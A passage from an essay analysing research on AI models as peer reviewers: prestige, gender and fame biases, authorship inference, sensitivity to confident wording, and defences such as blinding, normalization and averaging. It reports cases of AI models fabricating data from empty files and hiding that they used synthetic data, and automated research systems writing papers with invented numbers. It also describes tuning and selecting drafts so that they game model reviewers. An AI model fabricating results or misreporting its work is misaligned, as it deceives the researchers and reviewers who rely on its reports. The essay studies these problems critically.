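Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. On a score of 80 out of 100, either drop is less than a point. The reviewer also recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, compared with an overall rate of 6.7%, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The editor's penalty appeared in every field, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences.

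Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests across the fields, enough for some to look significant by chance. They therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After this correction, the editor's penalty remained significant in all three fields, but the reviewer's remained significant only in the physical sciences.

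The correction can't make up for the small number of articles. The experiment is convincing evidence that GPT-4o-mini treated these ten articles differently under these four affiliations, but weaker evidence about whole fields, since it included only three or four articles from each.

Gender had little effect on its own. The editor scored women 0.2% lower than men, and the reviewer scored them about the same. However, the gap between women and men depended on the university:

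> interaction = (women − men at less prestigious universities) − (women − men at prestigious universities)

The effect of gender on rejection recommendations differed by 1.6 percentage points between the more and less prestigious universities, and this difference remained significant after the correction (p = 0.013). Women at the less prestigious universities did somewhat worse than men there, while women at Harvard and Stanford did somewhat better, but neither gap was significant by itself after correction. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that women at less prestigious universities fared worse than their male colleagues. The effects of race were also small, at 0.3% or less on the quality scores.

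The most striking result in the abstract is less secure. Naming an author lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. But only 500 reviews in this comparison were of papers with no named author, and 8.2% of them recommended rejection. That rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a standard error of only 0.35 points because they grouped the reviews by author name. Those 500 reviews presumably form a single group, and the method tends to understate uncertainty in that case.

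### Prejudice or a reasonable guess?

Howell and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-nano, a related model, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors, to see what the affiliations might suggest to a model. It gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and made them tenured far more often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also made 54.6% of the men tenured but only 31.1% of the women, a wider gap than the national one (53.7% and 40.8%). These assumptions could explain the prestige penalty, but they don't translate directly into scores, since the reviews showed almost no gender gap despite the large one in the CVs.

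Howell and colleagues argue that the penalty is unjustified because affiliation carried no information in their audit, where every author had submitted the same text. Their argument doesn't extend to real submissions, where affiliation may be weak evidence about things the paper doesn't show. A reviewer can't watch the experiments, and a well-equipped laboratory may be more likely to have run them carefully. A better objection is that reviewers should judge the paper, so a careful author at a small university shouldn't lose points because other people there are less careful.

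### Nine models and sixteen institutions

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested more models on more papers. They gave nine models 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They attributed each paper in turn to authors at eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State University. They compared each paper's rating under every highly ranked affiliation with its rating under every lower-ranked one.

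The table shows the results for the rejected papers. The gender columns compare male and female names at MIT. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | High-ranked affiliation scored higher | Low-ranked affiliation scored higher | Male name scored higher | Female name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 18.8% |
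| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3% | 10.4% | 11.2% | 9.0% |
| Mistral Small | 14.3% | 4.4% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0% | 10.7% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

All nine models significantly favored the high-ranked institutions, though most ratings did not change. Gender had no consistent effect. For example, QwQ favored women at MIT, while Gemini favored neither sex there but favored men at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia (19.0% to 13.3%).

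The gender columns also give a rough idea of how often ratings change by chance. With the two DeepSeek models, swapping a male name for a female one changed the rating almost as often as swapping the institution did, so most of the changes after an institution swap were probably noise.

The two groups of institutions differed in country as well as prestige, and the researchers matched the names to the country, so the author at MIT might be Liam Smith and the author at Lagos Musa Adebayo. The models could have been responding to the country or to the ethnicity the name suggested. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier audits had not varied prestige and country independently. The pairs of American universities in *Prestige over merit* avoid this problem and suggest that prestige has some effect of its own.

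A few reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One called it "a good sign" that the authors came from Carnegie Mellon, and one by Gemini raised the concern that an author in Lagos might lack resources. Occasionally a model gave an author at a lesser-known institution the benefit of the doubt and rated the paper higher.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a "soft" rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For accepted papers, Ministral's ordinary ratings favored the high-ranked institution in 4.3% of comparisons and the low-ranked one in 1.5%. With soft ratings, the figures were 68.6% and 26.6%. The researchers interpret this as a bias that safety training has hidden. A simpler explanation is that small differences don't show up in whole-number ratings. The soft ratings broke nearly all the ties, but the ratio of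 high-ranked to low-ranked wins hardly changed (2.9 with ordinary ratings, 2.6 with soft ones), and a win can reflect a tiny difference in probability.

Affiliations could still change decisions. The researchers set a threshold for each model that matched ICLR's acceptance rate, then compared decisions with and without a named author. With Gemini, a high-ranked affiliation moved 16.7% of rejected papers above the threshold and 10.3% of accepted ones below it. A low-ranked affiliation moved 10.3% up and 17.5% down. With QwQ, even a low-ranked affiliation moved more papers up than down, so adding any author can itself have an effect. The fairest way to measure the effect of prestige is therefore to compare two named institutions, just as comparing two opposite rewrites is better than testing one.

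### Famous authors

Two early studies, both from 2024, found modest effects. Ye and colleagues replaced the authors' details on 500 papers, a better test than their comparison of papers of different lengths. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, the share of favorable ratings rose from 36.8% to 40.8% when the papers were attributed to leading universities, 41.6% for companies such as Google and OpenAI, and 41.2% for three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. These are gains of 20 to 24 papers in 500, some of which could be noise. The other study, a short one of medical abstracts by von Wedel and colleagues, appeared in JAMA. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it as evidence that affiliation can have a small but detectable effect in medicine.

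Effects were larger in economics. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four models rate 330 papers under different names and affiliations, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of leading male economists than with no name. That difference was larger than the gap between its ratings for papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also favored famous economists. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not, but all four models favored MIT and Harvard affiliations.

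Randomly generated names, male or female, did not significantly change scores compared with no name. The models seem to have rewarded fame rather than the mere presence of a name. GPT, Gemma and Llama also rated papers lower under the names of leading female economists than under those of leading male economists. This may not be a response to gender, because the men and women could differ in fame, and random female names did not significantly lower scores.

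People can respond to fame much more strongly. The same paper describes a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent reviewers a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the lesser-known author's. These results come from one manuscript and can't be converted into points on a model's scale, but a model that favors famous authors may still favor them less than the people it assists do.

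### Is the null result really different?

Alharbi found no effect of affiliation on scores in a test with 165 papers from ICLR 2026 and two open-weight models. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.44 with highly ranked institutions and 7.38 with less prestigious ones, while Pixtral Large gave them 7.13 and 7.08. These differences are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about the same size as the penalties in *Prestige over merit*. The two studies reach opposite conclusions mainly because *Prestige over merit* had 80,000 named reviews for each outcome and could detect such small effects.

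There are other reasons to be cautious about this null result. The less prestigious institutions were fictitious, so they had no reputation to influence the models. The models also gave nearly every paper about a 7, which left little room for anything to change the score.

### Stated credentials

An author's stated seniority and publication record can also affect scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues described the same author as either a senior researcher or an undergraduate, and in another test as having either 100 publications at leading venues or none. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and two other models rated the senior researcher higher more than a quarter of the time, and rarely rated the undergraduate higher. Every model rated the author with 100 publications higher in at least 20% of comparisons, and several did so in more than 40%. These effects look larger than those of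 affiliation, although the contrasts are also more extreme.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, attached invented CVs or famous names to abstracts and had four models score them. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. But the researchers looked for gains among the tenth of abstracts with the lowest original scores and for losses among the tenth with the highest. Regression to the mean could produce both the gains and the losses even if the models ignored the CVs, and turning off the models' randomness, as the researchers did, doesn't fully prevent it. They already had scores for the same 500 abstracts with weak and strong CVs, so comparing those scores directly would have been a better test.

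In all these experiments, the credentials appeared beside the paper. Researchers have paid less attention to authority claimed within the text, such as frequent self-citation, thanks to a famous colleague, or a mention that earlier work won an award. The effect of these would be harder to isolate, because the reviewer may also learn something about the method from a self-citation.

### Do newer models still respond to names?

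Most of these audits used models from 2024 or early 2025. The best evidence on current models comes from a different task. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four short texts from 0 to 10, changing only a name in the filename. The models rated each text 152 times under each name.

Replacing "Sergey" with "Chen" changed scores by at most 0.05 points on average, but the average hid larger effects in opposite directions. Gemini rated an exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen and part of a book 0.35 points lower. Other audits may have missed similar effects. For instance, the gender results in *Justice in Judgment* could be close to zero overall because scores rose for some papers and fell for others.

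Popov then tested 90 machine-written texts. All three models gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename contained an AI system's name than when it contained a person's. This fits the preference for human labels that Haverals and Martin found with literary passages. In one small test, putting Claude's name in the filename raised Sonnet's mark when the text was part of the prompt but lowered it when the text was an uploaded file.

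The experiment shows that current models can still respond to a name that is irrelevant to the text. It doesn't show how they respond to prestige in a research paper, since none of the names was famous or came with an affiliation. Popov cites a 2026 study by Rospocher in which authors' citation records and institutions affected the scores models gave in peer review. Repeating the larger audits with current models would show whether the effect has shrunk.

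### What blinding removes

The obvious remedy is to hide the names, which is easy to do. This should work better with a model than with a person, who may recognise the work or look it up, because a model without web access has only what the conference gives it. Howell and colleagues argue that hiding names is more reliable than telling a model to ignore them, because instructions to be fair have had unstable effects in other high-stakes decisions.

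Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but most economics journals don't. A reviewer for any venue can also paste a public preprint into a chatbot with the names still on it. A model that can search the web, like the one in AAAI's pilot, might find the preprint while looking for related work.

Even in a blinded paper, the acknowledgments may name a laboratory, and many citations to one group can suggest who wrote it. Alharbi removed the acknowledgments and reference lists for this reason. But removing the references makes it harder for a reviewer to check how the paper relates to earlier work.

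Hiding names also does nothing about wording, since the models that marked down heavily hedged papers never saw the authors' names.

### Can a model work out who wrote the paper?

A model can sometimes identify a paper's authors even after their names are removed. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from the ten articles in their study, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them. The articles had appeared after the model's training data ended, but that data evidently included earlier drafts or news coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised the articles.

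Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether models could infer a paper's authors without having seen the paper. They gave Qwen2.5-72B a title, an abstract and five possible authors, one of them real. It ranked the real author first 42% of the time, while 20 graduate researchers did so 11% of the time. Because the researchers did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, the model is better described as about twice as accurate as chance than as about four times as accurate as a person.

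The model's success also depended on who the other four candidates were. The researchers measured how often the real author was in the smallest group of candidates to which the model assigned at least half the probability. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, this happened 84% of the time, with an average group of 1.8 people. When they were closely matched experts from a database called OpenAlex, it happened 51.5% of the time, with an average group of 2.8. A random group of that size would include the real author about 56% of the time. The model was therefore good at matching a paper to a field, but showed no ability to tell similar researchers apart in the hardest version of the test.

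A blinded reviewer, by contrast, is not given a list of candidates or asked to guess the author. Gloire and Mitra did not test whether a model's score changes when it can infer who wrote the paper. A test could have a model review papers blind, name their authors in a separate session, and then review the papers again with the real names attached. If the model had already been relying on its guesses, adding the names should change the scores less for papers whose authors it could identify.

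## Why are generated papers especially likely to benefit?

There are several reasons to expect the prose of generated papers to suit a model reviewer. Their strength depends on why wording affects a model's score at all. A model that receives the whole paper, including its tables, could in principle ignore the tone.

### Why would a model with the evidence respond to the tone?

Good writing and good research probably go together in the text that models learn from. If hedged claims often accompany weak results in that text, a model could learn to treat hedges as a warning sign, even when software inserted them. This would matter most when the model can't judge the evidence, which is probably often, since models miss many planted errors.

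This explanation is conjecture, and it doesn't fit all the results. If models treated good prose in general as a sign of good research, native-sounding English should have raised scores too, but it had almost no effect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied both fluency and confident framing because earlier work had linked fluent language to an author's credibility and confident framing to the credibility of the science. Of the two, only confident framing clearly raised the models' scores.

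*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020), the experiment mentioned earlier, found that human reviewers respond to language too. Models may have picked up habits like this from human writing. The comparison with the rewriting experiment is loose, though, because the non-native versions in that experiment were all fluent.

Training on human ratings is another possible cause. Developers train chat models partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. If people prefer confident answers, the model learns to write confidently, and it may apply the same preference when it scores a paper. But people don't always reward confidence. Human judges, for instance, ignored the expressions of doubt that swayed Llama-3-8B. A model that learns to write confidently also may not favor confidence when it grades. A direct test would have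 the same model score papers before and after this training, but nobody seems to have published such a test with AI peer reviewers.

Other evidence also suggests that language-model reviewers rely heavily on the abstract. Rewording the abstract alone can raise the score for soundness, and removing everything after the introduction hardly lowered the ratings from older models. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, asked GPT-4o whether a paper on anonymous decentralized computing had a strong research background and addressed an important question. GPT-4o gave much the same answer from the title and abstract as from the whole paper, but when given only the title, it described a different paper from the same batch. This was one question about one paper, and authors usually explain in the abstract why their question matters. The system also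 used a search step to select passages, so GPT-4o may not have received most of the full text.

The same researchers added an exaggerated sentence to one paper's abstract and conclusion, and the average of five scores rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. This is weak evidence, because shuffling the ten scores at random produces a gap at least this large about one time in five.

A review may also adopt the paper's description of itself. GPT-4o's answer about the decentralized-computing paper relied mainly on the abstract, so its praise largely repeated the paper's own case for its importance. Reviews usually open with a summary, and a model that writes the summary before the score then bases the score partly on its own restatement of the paper's claims. Whether this raises scores is again conjecture, but it would be easy to test by asking for the score first.

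### What model reviews leave unquestioned

The topics that model reviews cover make this last explanation more plausible. In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared reviews by eight models with expert reviews of 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. After checking that the model o3-mini agreed well with people, they used it to label each strength and weakness by its target (such as the method or the experiments) and by the quality at issue (validity, novelty, impact or clarity).

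The models and the experts both criticized validity most, but the models rarely criticized a paper for lack of novelty, while the experts did so regularly. Agreement between the two groups was 0.77 for remarks about validity and 0.13 for criticisms of novelty, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pattern was similar for large and small models, with and without extended reasoning. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues also found that reviews by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 emphasized different terms from human reviews.

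If a model seldom criticizes a paper's novelty, the paper's claim to be new usually goes unchallenged. Without a search tool, the model also has little to check that claim against except the paper's account of earlier work. This would help explain why framing affects scores more than grammar does, but Shin and colleagues studied only the content of reviews, not whether the models gave papers credit for unchallenged claims.

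The models also listed about as many strengths as weaknesses regardless of the paper, while the experts' lists varied. The prompt probably encouraged this, because its template had the same number of slots for strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer that always lists several strengths may well take them from the paper's list of contributions.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the models neglect novelty because of how they are designed and trained. When they trained GPT-4o further on expert reviews, it criticized novelty about as often as people did, which supports the idea that training plays a part. But its overall agreement with the experts about individual papers fell from 0.35 to 0.31. It seems to have learned how often experts comment on each topic without learning which comments apply to which papers.

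### Fluency without effort

Good prose used to take time, and people who took care over the writing had often taken care over the experiments too. A reviewer could therefore treat good writing as some evidence of careful research.

Suppose half of all papers come from careful researchers, who write well 80% of the time, and half from careless ones, who write well 30% of the time. Then 73% of the well-written papers come from careful researchers, and a reviewer who can't check the experiments has some reason to trust good writing. If a language model now writes everyone's papers, all of them read well, and only 50% of the well-written papers come from careful researchers. Good writing then no longer helps a reviewer tell the two groups apart, but a reviewer that learned from older papers would still trust it as if the figure were 73%.

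The same reasoning applies to confidence. A researcher who makes a bold claim risks embarrassment if it is false, so the boldness is some evidence that the claim is true. An automated system has no reputation to lose, although the person who submits its paper does.

Papers are already cheap to generate. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested an early system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes the papers. Seven papers cost $42 in model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work each. They estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write a paper of the same quality. FARS, a newer system, produced 100 papers in 228 hours at about $1,040 each. With either system, it costs no more to write confidently about a failed experiment than about a successful one.

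### Finished papers, unsound research

The ease of generating polished prose matters more because automated systems also write up unsound work. In a test by Beel and colleagues, which used GPT-4o, five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

One experiment was meant to vary the number of rounds, from two to five, in a method for testing models. The code kept the number at two and never reran the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared better than it could be. Another paper presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success for energy efficiency, without discussing the increase in memory use. The system had also classified all twelve ideas as novel, including well-known techniques. A reviewer that rarely questions novelty would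 probably accept such claims.

However, these papers were not very polished. Some had missing figures, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven. Its reviews criticized the single small dataset and the weak theoretical justification, but missed the flawed results. The rejections aren't strong evidence that it could identify bad work, because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, four of which human reviewers had accepted.

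*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, for example because a data file was empty. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. Seven models attempted every task, and the researchers judged 36 of the 231 runs (16%) to be outright misconduct. Adding runs with unsound methods but no misconduct brings the total to 34.2%.

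All seven models made up data when the file was empty. In one run, Claude received a table of sensor readings with column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average temperatures and vibration levels for machines that didn't exist, and recommended a maintenance schedule. The fabricated reports were plausible, consistent and in the expected format, so nothing in the writing revealed the problem.

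The instructions affected whether the models admitted to using synthetic data. The standard prompt forbade them to stop or report failure. Under this prompt, on the three tasks with missing data, the models completed the work with synthetic data in 57% of repeated runs and hid this in 21%. Without those instructions, they still used synthetic data in 56% of runs but hid it in only 3%.

Models often admitted a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. This could be a particular weakness when model reviewers are instructed to reward authors for being open about limitations, as they were in the laundering experiment. The reviewer may give credit for the disclaimer while accepting the result it undermines.

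Every task was a trap, so the 34.2% does not estimate how often automated research goes wrong. Each kind of misconduct had only three tasks, and the researchers labeled the runs themselves without measuring how well they agreed. Still, the benchmark shows that recent models can produce a complete and convincing report with no data behind it. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that language-model reviewers can give acceptable scores to convincing papers whose research is unsound.

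### Choosing among drafts

A generated paper may also benefit because the same kind of model wrote and reviewed it, as the higher scores for machine-polished text in *LLM-REVal* suggest. But a system that starts out with a different style can still benefit from a reviewer's preferences if it writes several drafts, has a model score them and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a system writes four drafts about the same finished experiments. Each draft deserves a 5, but its score also depends on chance and on how the reviewer responds to the wording.

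| Draft | Deserved score | Effect of wording | Chance | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 4.9 |
| B | 5.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 5.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 5.8 |
| D | 5.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 5.0 |

The system keeps draft C, which scored 0.8 points more than it deserved. Half of that excess was luck and will on average disappear when the paper gets a new review. The other half came from wording that the reviewer scores too highly, and it will remain if the new reviewer has the same bias. The system selects this wording without being told which wording raises scores, or even that wording matters.

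The part of the winning draft's advantage that comes from wording, and so lasts when the draft is reviewed again, grows with the number of drafts. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the effect of wording has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and chance has one of 0.5, the best of ten drafts will score about 0.9 points above average, and about 0.24 of that will last. Averaging four reviews of each draft before choosing would select more strongly for wording, because it would halve the noise. The winning score would then be only 0.6 points above average, but 0.35 of that would last.

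Real drafts may also differ in their research, in which case selection can do some good. The lasting gain divides between research and wording in proportion to their variances. If the quality of the research has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the effect of wording still has one of 0.3, four-fifths of the lasting gain comes from better research. Part of the gain in the ARIS run that Kong and colleagues describe presumably came from better research too. Selection is most harmful once the experiments are finished and only the text changes, which is also when another draft is easiest to produce.

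A human author can use the same method with a chatbot, so the advantage isn't limited to fully generated papers. But few people would write ten versions of a paper by hand, while an automated system can do so routinely.

### Reviewers that mark rewrites down

Some reviewers lower a paper's score after a model has rewritten it, which counts against this argument. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in the confidence experiment, and Li, Wang and colleagues saw the same with highly rated papers. If a reviewer took half a point off every machine-written paper, choosing the best of ten drafts in the example above would recover only about half of the loss, so a generated paper would score lower than the same research written up by a person.

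Missing references to appendices and regression to the mean could explain the losses, though, so neither result shows that a reviewer penalizes machine prose. Reviewers in the laundering experiment gave higher scores after rewriting, so the effect probably depends on the instructions and on which models do the writing and reviewing.

This makes the benefit less certain for authors who don't know which model a conference uses. A style that one reviewer favors may lose points with another, and a system that selects drafts with the wrong reviewer could make its paper worse. Authors who can query the conference's model, or a closely related one, don't have this problem. But even their papers may lose more from weak research than they gain from wording, since the AI reviewers on the AiraXiv platform gave generated papers lower scores than human-written ones.

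### Can authors and reviewers get stuck?

If wording and familiar structure get papers accepted, authors may change the research they choose to do. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) modeled this process as a game in which two large populations, authors and reviewers, gradually shift toward whichever practice benefits them more.

Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around the likely review, and exploratory research, which is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers choose between careful review, which checks the important claims, and proxy review, which relies on easily judged signs of merit such as presentation. People and machines can follow either practice.

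An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work, with an acceptance worth 1. The researchers made up these values to illustrate the model:

| Research | Payoff under careful review | Payoff under proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |

Let y be the share of reviews that are proxy reviews and x the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research. Then:

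> advantage of acceptance-oriented research = −0.1 + 0.4y
>
> advantage of proxy review = −0.2 + 0.4x

Authors prefer acceptance-oriented research once more than a quarter of reviews are proxy reviews. Reviewers prefer proxy review once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research, because the extra papers add to their workload and make shortcuts more valuable.

The model has two stable outcomes: either all authors explore and all reviewers review carefully, or all authors aim for acceptance and all reviewers rely on proxies. In the second outcome, a single author who starts exploring gets fewer acceptances and a single reviewer who starts checking claims spends more time, so neither has a reason to change first. The outcome depends on the starting point and on how quickly authors and reviewers adapt. When both adapted at the same rate, 532 of 1,681 starting points led to careful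 review.

In the example, both outcomes have a 65% acceptance rate, so publication counts would look the same. Liu and colleagues set the scientific value of an accepted paper at 1 for exploratory research and 0.6 for acceptance-oriented research. The value per submission is then 0.65 with careful review and 0.39 with proxy review. This loss follows from the assumed values. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, proxy review would give the better outcome, at 0.78 per submission, though everyone would behave as before.

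Faster production is the part of the model most relevant to generated papers. If authors can submit two acceptance-oriented papers in the time one exploratory paper takes, their payoff under careful review is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploring. The careful outcome is then no longer stable, even though reviewing started out good.

To restore the careful outcome at the original rate of production, a conference would have to guarantee careful review for more than 75% of submissions, or pay reviewers enough to make up for the time careful review takes. The payments can be temporary if they last until enough authors and reviewers have changed their habits.

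The model shows that such a cycle is possible, but not that one is under way. Liu and colleagues did not estimate its numbers from data. The closest evidence they cite for the difference between careful and proxy review is Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which people were more likely to select the more novel proposals but GPT-4o was not. The basic version of the model puts no limit on how many papers a conference can accept. When the researchers added a limit, a community that began with mostly careful review continued that way, but about a quarter of its authors did acceptance-oriented research.

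The two stable outcomes also depend on reviewers taking more shortcuts as their workload grows. People plausibly do this, since they may check less or hand the job to a chatbot when they have too many papers. The assumption applies less well to a conference that already uses model reviewers, because the conference can buy the same amount of computation for each submission, however many it receives.

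## What makes automated review depend less on presentation?

A conference can afford to do more than run each submission through a model once. Baumann and colleagues paid about 25 cents to have a model rewrite a whole paper, so rewriting 30,000 submissions would cost about $7,500. It is harder to find a way to use the extra computation that makes scores depend less on wording.

### Putting every paper into the same style

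Hiding authors' names works because every paper then reaches the reviewer with the same names, namely none. Normalization applies this idea to the prose. A model rewrites every submission into one style, or extracts its claims, methods and results into a fixed form, and the reviewer scores only that version. The earlier model of a score (quality + b × presentation + noise) shows why this should help. If every paper has the same presentation, the middle term is the same for all of them and drops out of the difference between two scores:

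> score of paper A − score of paper B = difference in quality + difference in noise

Rewriting every paper in the same style leaves the reviewer as sensitive to wording as before, but wording can't change the ranking because it no longer differs between papers. This works without knowing how strongly wording affects scores, or in which direction. Side effects of the rewriting don't change the ranking either, if they are the same for every paper. But a conference with a fixed acceptance threshold would have to reset it, because rewriting can raise or lower all the scores together. Kaneko's ordinary paraphrases of abstracts scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the originals under the instructions of four conferences.

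In practice a normalizer will equalize some features and miss others. Splitting presentation into two parts shows what remains:

> score = quality + b₁ × polish + b₂ × framing + noise

A normalizer that corrects grammar and evens out vocabulary removes differences in polish but leaves differences in framing. In the rewriting experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, polish hardly affected scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for assertive and cautious framing differed by 0.41 points, so this normalizer would remove almost none of the bias. One that also removed three-quarters of the difference in framing would cut Sonnet's gap to about 0.1 points, if the gap shrinks in proportion.

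Framing is hard to normalize because the wording alone doesn't show whether a strong claim is inflated. The boldest version of the invented data-filter paper calls the filter "a general solution". A normalizer told to preserve every claim has to keep this one, so the reviewer still receives the overclaim, only in neutral prose. A normalizer told to weaken inflated claims has to compare them with the results, which is the reviewer's job, and it would correct the authors' mistake before the reviewer could mark it down. Deleting all hedges is no safer, because a "may" is sometimes the only sign of a failed trial.

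Kaneko tested a limited form of this defence. A model had searched about 250 rewordings of each abstract for the one that scored highest, and paraphrasing that version again before review removed part of the gain. Because a conference wouldn't know which passage an author had tuned, Kaneko also left the abstract alone and paraphrased between one and ten other paragraphs, chosen at random. This had a smaller effect, which grew with the number of paragraphs. Some of the drop in scores may have been regression to the mean, since each abstract had been selected for its high score. Paraphrasing probably works best against phrases that happen to suit one reviewer. It should do less against bold or hesitant claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps them.

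A fixed form leaves less room for tone and may also make omissions easier to notice. Models are poor at noticing missing information, but in *AbsenceBench* they did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. If a paper didn't report the number of random seeds or the datasets on which its method did worse, a form with fields for them would show blanks. However, the model that fills in the form reads the paper's prose first, and might enter "validated on diverse datasets" for a paper that used three similar ones. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which models score papers from such forms.

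Normalization can also introduce errors. Some of the automatic rewrites that Baumann and colleagues read contained invented results or interpretations. If 1% of normalized papers had such errors, reviewers would judge 300 of 30,000 submissions partly on content their authors never wrote. Authors could check the normalized version before review, but some would use the chance to tune it in their favor. If authors made up a result, normalization would present it in the same sober style as real results.

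Good writers would also lose the credit they deserve for clarity if only the normalized paper were scored. A conference could avoid this by scoring clarity on the original paper and soundness, evidence and contribution on the normalized one.

### Averaging over reviews and rewrites

Model scores are somewhat unreliable, and the usual remedy is to average several of them. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. Its scores are more reliable than that figure suggests, because ten identical scores are a strict standard. If each run had a one-in-eighteen chance of departing from a paper's usual score, all ten would agree for about 56% of papers.

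Averaging n independent reviews divides the noise by √n but leaves the b × presentation term unchanged, so the advantage of assertive wording becomes more consistent. Sonnet's scores for one paper vary by about 0.5 points between runs, and the assertive version of a paper scores 0.41 points above the cautious one on average. If the noise follows a bell curve and we ignore rounding, the assertive version gets the higher score about 72% of the time with one review of each version, and 99% of the time with the average of 16 reviews of each.

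Averaging review scores over several rewrites of a paper reduces the effect of wording that differs between them, such as a clumsy sentence or an elegant one, but it doesn't correct for an inflated claim that all the rewrites repeat.

A mixed panel does somewhat better because models differ in their biases, but these cancel only if some models have opposite biases. All six models in the confidence experiment favored assertive wording. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Sonnet would have an average gap of about 0.26 points, smaller than Sonnet's alone (0.41) but larger than GPT-5.5's alone (0.14).

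Tuning an abstract to raise one model's scores also raises its scores from other models. Kaneko's tuned abstracts gained 1.5 to 1.8 points with the model whose scores guided the tuning, and 0.5 to 1.1 points with other models. A conference that kept its choice of model secret, or used several, would therefore reduce the gain but not remove it.

Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. Part of the agreement between models presumably reflects real quality, and human ratings are too noisy for anything to correlate strongly with them. Guo's figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between two individual human reviewers. If models and people were all imperfect judges of the same quality, a model's scores and a person's should therefore correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.15), or 0.27. The observed correlation between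 models and people is lower, which suggests that the models share some leanings that people don't. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and years, and the shared leanings could concern topics or methods rather than wording.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors do less damage because they are spread over people with different expertise and partly cancel, whereas one rewriting strategy can raise scores from several models at once. This is a good argument about tuning papers to raise scores, but a weaker general defence of human panels, since people also share biases that averaging doesn't remove, such as favoring famous authors. For panels of AI reviewers, Liu and colleagues propose that conferences should not count several agents built on the same model as independent confirmation.

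### Checking claims against the evidence

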